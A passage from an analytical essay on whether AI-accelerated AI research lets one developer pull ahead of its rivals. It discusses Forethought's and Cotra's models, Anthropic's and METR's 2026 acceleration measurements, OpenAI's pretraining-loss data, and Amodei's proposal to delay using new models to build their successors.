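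The more hardware matters in this model, therefore, the more a project depends on the outside world. Investors can reduce this dependence by paying for the chips, because the AI can then spend all its effort on algorithms, which rivals can't buy. But if developers license their algorithms to one another, anyone with enough money can assemble a leading system, and Hoffman thought a single winner would then be unlikely. The model doesn't include leaks, so it probably makes a secretive project look safer from its rivals than it would be.

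#### How quickly AI could take over research

*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), a paper from the research group Forethought, estimated that the computing power needed to run a model of a given ability falls about tenfold each year, while the computing power available for running models grows about 2.5 times. Together these let the world run 25 times as many AI researchers each year as the year before, whereas human research effort grows by about 4% a year.

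Suppose that AI and human researchers contribute equally at some date. A year later, AI's share of the total would be

25 / (25 + 1.04) ≈ 96%.

The paper concluded that AI would probably produce a century's worth of technological progress in less than ten years. If that is right, AI running in data centres could be doing almost all research within a year or so of matching human effort. But the estimate is for the whole world, and any one developer's share of that progress would depend largely on who owns the chips.

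### Hanson's reply and the limits of computing power

Hanson replies that AI which helps with one project's research helps other people's research too. A feedback loop gives one project an advantage only if it works much better inside the project than outside. Keeping discoveries secret also costs the project money it could have used to grow. He compares expecting one project to invent superintelligence to hearing in the year 1000 that industry was coming and picturing a blacksmith creating an industry by himself, when industry needed thousands of inventions in thousands of places.

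The point about money looks weaker than it did. A developer can sell access to a model without revealing how the model was trained, and can keep a better one for its own research, so it can keep its methods secret without losing much revenue. The leading developers are also no longer small projects. Hanson's first point is still strong, because the developers closest behind the leader have AI that is almost as good at research.

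Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, used a simple model that helps to show how much this matters. Researchers need computing power to test their ideas as well as time to think of them. If the two are equally important, the pace of research is

R = √(L × K),

where L is the amount of research labour, including AI's, and K is the computing power for experiments. Nine times as much labour makes research only three times as fast if the number of chips stays the same.

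Take a leader whose AI multiplies its researchers' labour by 10. Compared with a rival that has equally many chips and no such AI, it does research about 3.2 times as fast. But a rival that is a few months behind might have AI that multiplies labour by 5, and then the leader is only

√(10 / 5) ≈ 1.4

times as fast. A rival with twice as many chips for experiments would make up even that difference.

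Cotra pointed out that diminishing returns also slow progress. Researchers find the easier improvements first, so a developer needs more and more labour to keep up the same pace. The leader reaches the harder problems first, while its followers are still working on ones that somebody has already solved.

A shortage of chips can also help a leader that has more of them than its rivals. AI systems that do research run on chips, so a developer with ten times as much computing power as its rival can run more of them and test more of their ideas. That could widen the gap between American and Chinese developers even if their algorithms were equally good. The Forethought paper projected that the largest training runs would grow about another 10,000-fold before they reached limits on power and other resources, probably within a decade. A leader that reached those limits first would have to rely on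 better algorithms alone while its followers were still adding chips.

### Signs of a speed-up in 2026

Developers have begun to publish figures on how much AI contributes to their research. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* estimated that its model Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development work in August 2026, up from under 1% in February. Anthropic's own models did the rating, and people supervised the work.

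The 26% measures how much of the work Claude led, which may be quite different from how much faster the work went. The tasks Claude led may have been the more routine ones. How long a lead lasts depends on the in-house share, and the 26% doesn't measure that either, because people also make discoveries in-house and Claude may be working out things that rivals already know. If OpenAI's and Google's models lead as much of their companies' research, Claude's 26% gives Anthropic no advantage over them.

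METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, looked at speed more directly, with access to Anthropic's internal evidence. According to Cotra's summary, Anthropic's models had improved about twice as fast since October 2025 as in the year before, and AI was probably most of the reason the faster pace had lasted. METR's range was wide, from about 1.3 to 3 times (Mowshowitz, 2026, *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*). Cotra estimated that AI must have multiplied the labour of Anthropic's researchers by roughly 4 to 9 at first, and perhaps by 10 now, to double overall progress. Anthropic's staff informally put the multiplier at about 12.

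Outsiders can't check much of this. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said its aim was "removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". The redactions are unusually direct evidence that a leading developer is withholding ideas it thinks its rivals could use. They don't show that the rivals lack those ideas, because Anthropic can't be sure what OpenAI has already found and could misjudge it, as GCHQ misjudged what Diffie and Hellman had found.

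#### One speed-up or several

The blogger nostalgebraist doubted that AI had caused Anthropic's speed-up. In a comment on the forum LessWrong, he pointed out that OpenAI's models had begun improving about twice as fast in 2024, when the company introduced reasoning models. Anthropic's models had sped up by a similar amount only in late 2025. Each company had sped up once, and Anthropic then caught up. He suggested that Anthropic's speed-up might have come from the same advance in reinforcement learning, which it made later.

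If he is right, only OpenAI had the faster pace for about a year, and then a rival reached it too. That is hard to reconcile with the hearsay that Anthropic had reproduced the technique within two weeks, unless making it work on a large scale took far longer than making it work at all. METR's conclusion also rests on evidence that nostalgebraist could not see. Either way, the first company to double its pace did not stay ahead permanently.

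#### OpenAI's pretraining loss

OpenAI's figures measure something narrower. A language model first learns to predict the next token in a huge amount of text, a stage that developers call pretraining. Reinforcement learning comes afterwards. If p is the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next, its loss is the average of

−log p,

so a lower loss means better prediction. Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, published the loss of 13 OpenAI models on a fixed sample of the company's own code. He acknowledged that this gave competitors a clearer picture of where OpenAI stood.

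Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, analysed the data for METR. Loss had fallen by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year since, which is 7.1 times as fast. (If these are natural logarithms, the typical probability of the right token used to rise by about 2% a year and now rises by about 17%.)

This doesn't mean that OpenAI's models are improving seven times as fast overall. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) reports that GPT-4o and o3 had roughly the same pretraining loss but capability scores of 127 and 149, and that much of the difference came from reinforcement learning. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) notes that loss barely changed in the almost three years between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, while OpenAI's models became much more capable.

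The cause of the faster fall is also uncertain. *gw's Shortform* (gw, 2026) offers an explanation that doesn't depend on AI helping with the research. OpenAI had struggled to make its pretraining runs larger for about two years, and its president, Greg Brockman, described the model it finished around March 2026 as the result of two years of research. Ordinary improvements may therefore have piled up and arrived all at once, together with a big increase in computing power. In that case the fast fall should end once OpenAI has used them up, but it could continue if AI is finding the improvements.

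The data show very little about rivals. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) published Anthropic's loss curve, which also falls over time, on 4 December. But a loss depends on the test text and on how the developer splits it into tokens, so nobody can tell which company is ahead by comparing the two curves. To compare all the rivals, we would also need curves from Google and the Chinese developers, ideally measured on the same text.

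The gaps between released models are better evidence on this point, and they have stayed at several months. A follower that stays six months behind while the leader doubles its pace must have roughly doubled its own pace too, so most of the speed-up so far has probably been shared. But at the doubled pace, a six-month gap covers about twice as much progress as before, and the comparison leaves out anything the leaders have not released.

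### A wait before AI helps to build its successor

Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, proposed a law that would slow the feedback loop directly by making developers wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days, after training a significantly more capable model before using it to improve future ones. A government agency could make the wait much longer. Amodei admitted that Anthropic's own strategy contains a tension, because being ahead gives the company more influence over how others behave but also speeds up the whole field.

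Whether a leader can wait alone without losing its lead depends on how far behind the next developer is. The leading American developers are usually so close that if one waited 90 days and the others didn't, a competitor could well be using an equally good model in its research before the wait was over. A law requiring all of them to wait would remove this problem among American developers. Chinese developers would not have to obey it, but they are roughly four to ten months behind, so a single wait of two or three months would still leave an American leader between one and eight months ahead.

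Each new model would start another wait, but the delays would not simply add up, because researchers could keep using the previous model in the meantime. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, modelled a wait of 60 to 90 days for every improvement from January 2027. In the model, these waits delayed the full automation of AI research by about two months, and AI that could do nearly all office work by about three and a half to five months. These are the middle values of very wide ranges. The first delay is well within the American lead over China, but the second could use up the whole lead if it is only four months.

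That comparison probably exaggerates the loss, since Chinese developers learn a good deal from American models and would learn less if those models improved more slowly. But the wait could also help them if a developer sold its new model in the meantime, because a foreign customer could then use the model for AI research before the developer itself was allowed to.

Anthropic has adopted a much shorter wait of 14 days as an experiment, and is delaying its next pretraining run by at least six weeks. A 14-day wait is shorter than most of the gaps between the leading developers. Lifland estimated that if Anthropic kept to it throughout the speed-up, it would push back the two milestones by about two and four weeks. The pretraining delay, though longer, would push them back by only two or three days, because the company's other research would continue. The mathematician Olle Häggström was scathing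 in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (2026). He assumed that six more generations of Claude might be enough to reach dangerous abilities, in which case six waits of 14 days would add up to only 12 weeks, even if all work stopped during each one.

Lifland welcomed the longer wait but thought that making superintelligent AI safe would take many years of slower progress. No estimate of the American lead over China is close to that long, so he wanted the two countries to agree on a slowdown. Amodei also wants the United States to try to coordinate with China, but he opposes a general pause, partly because he thinks authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first.
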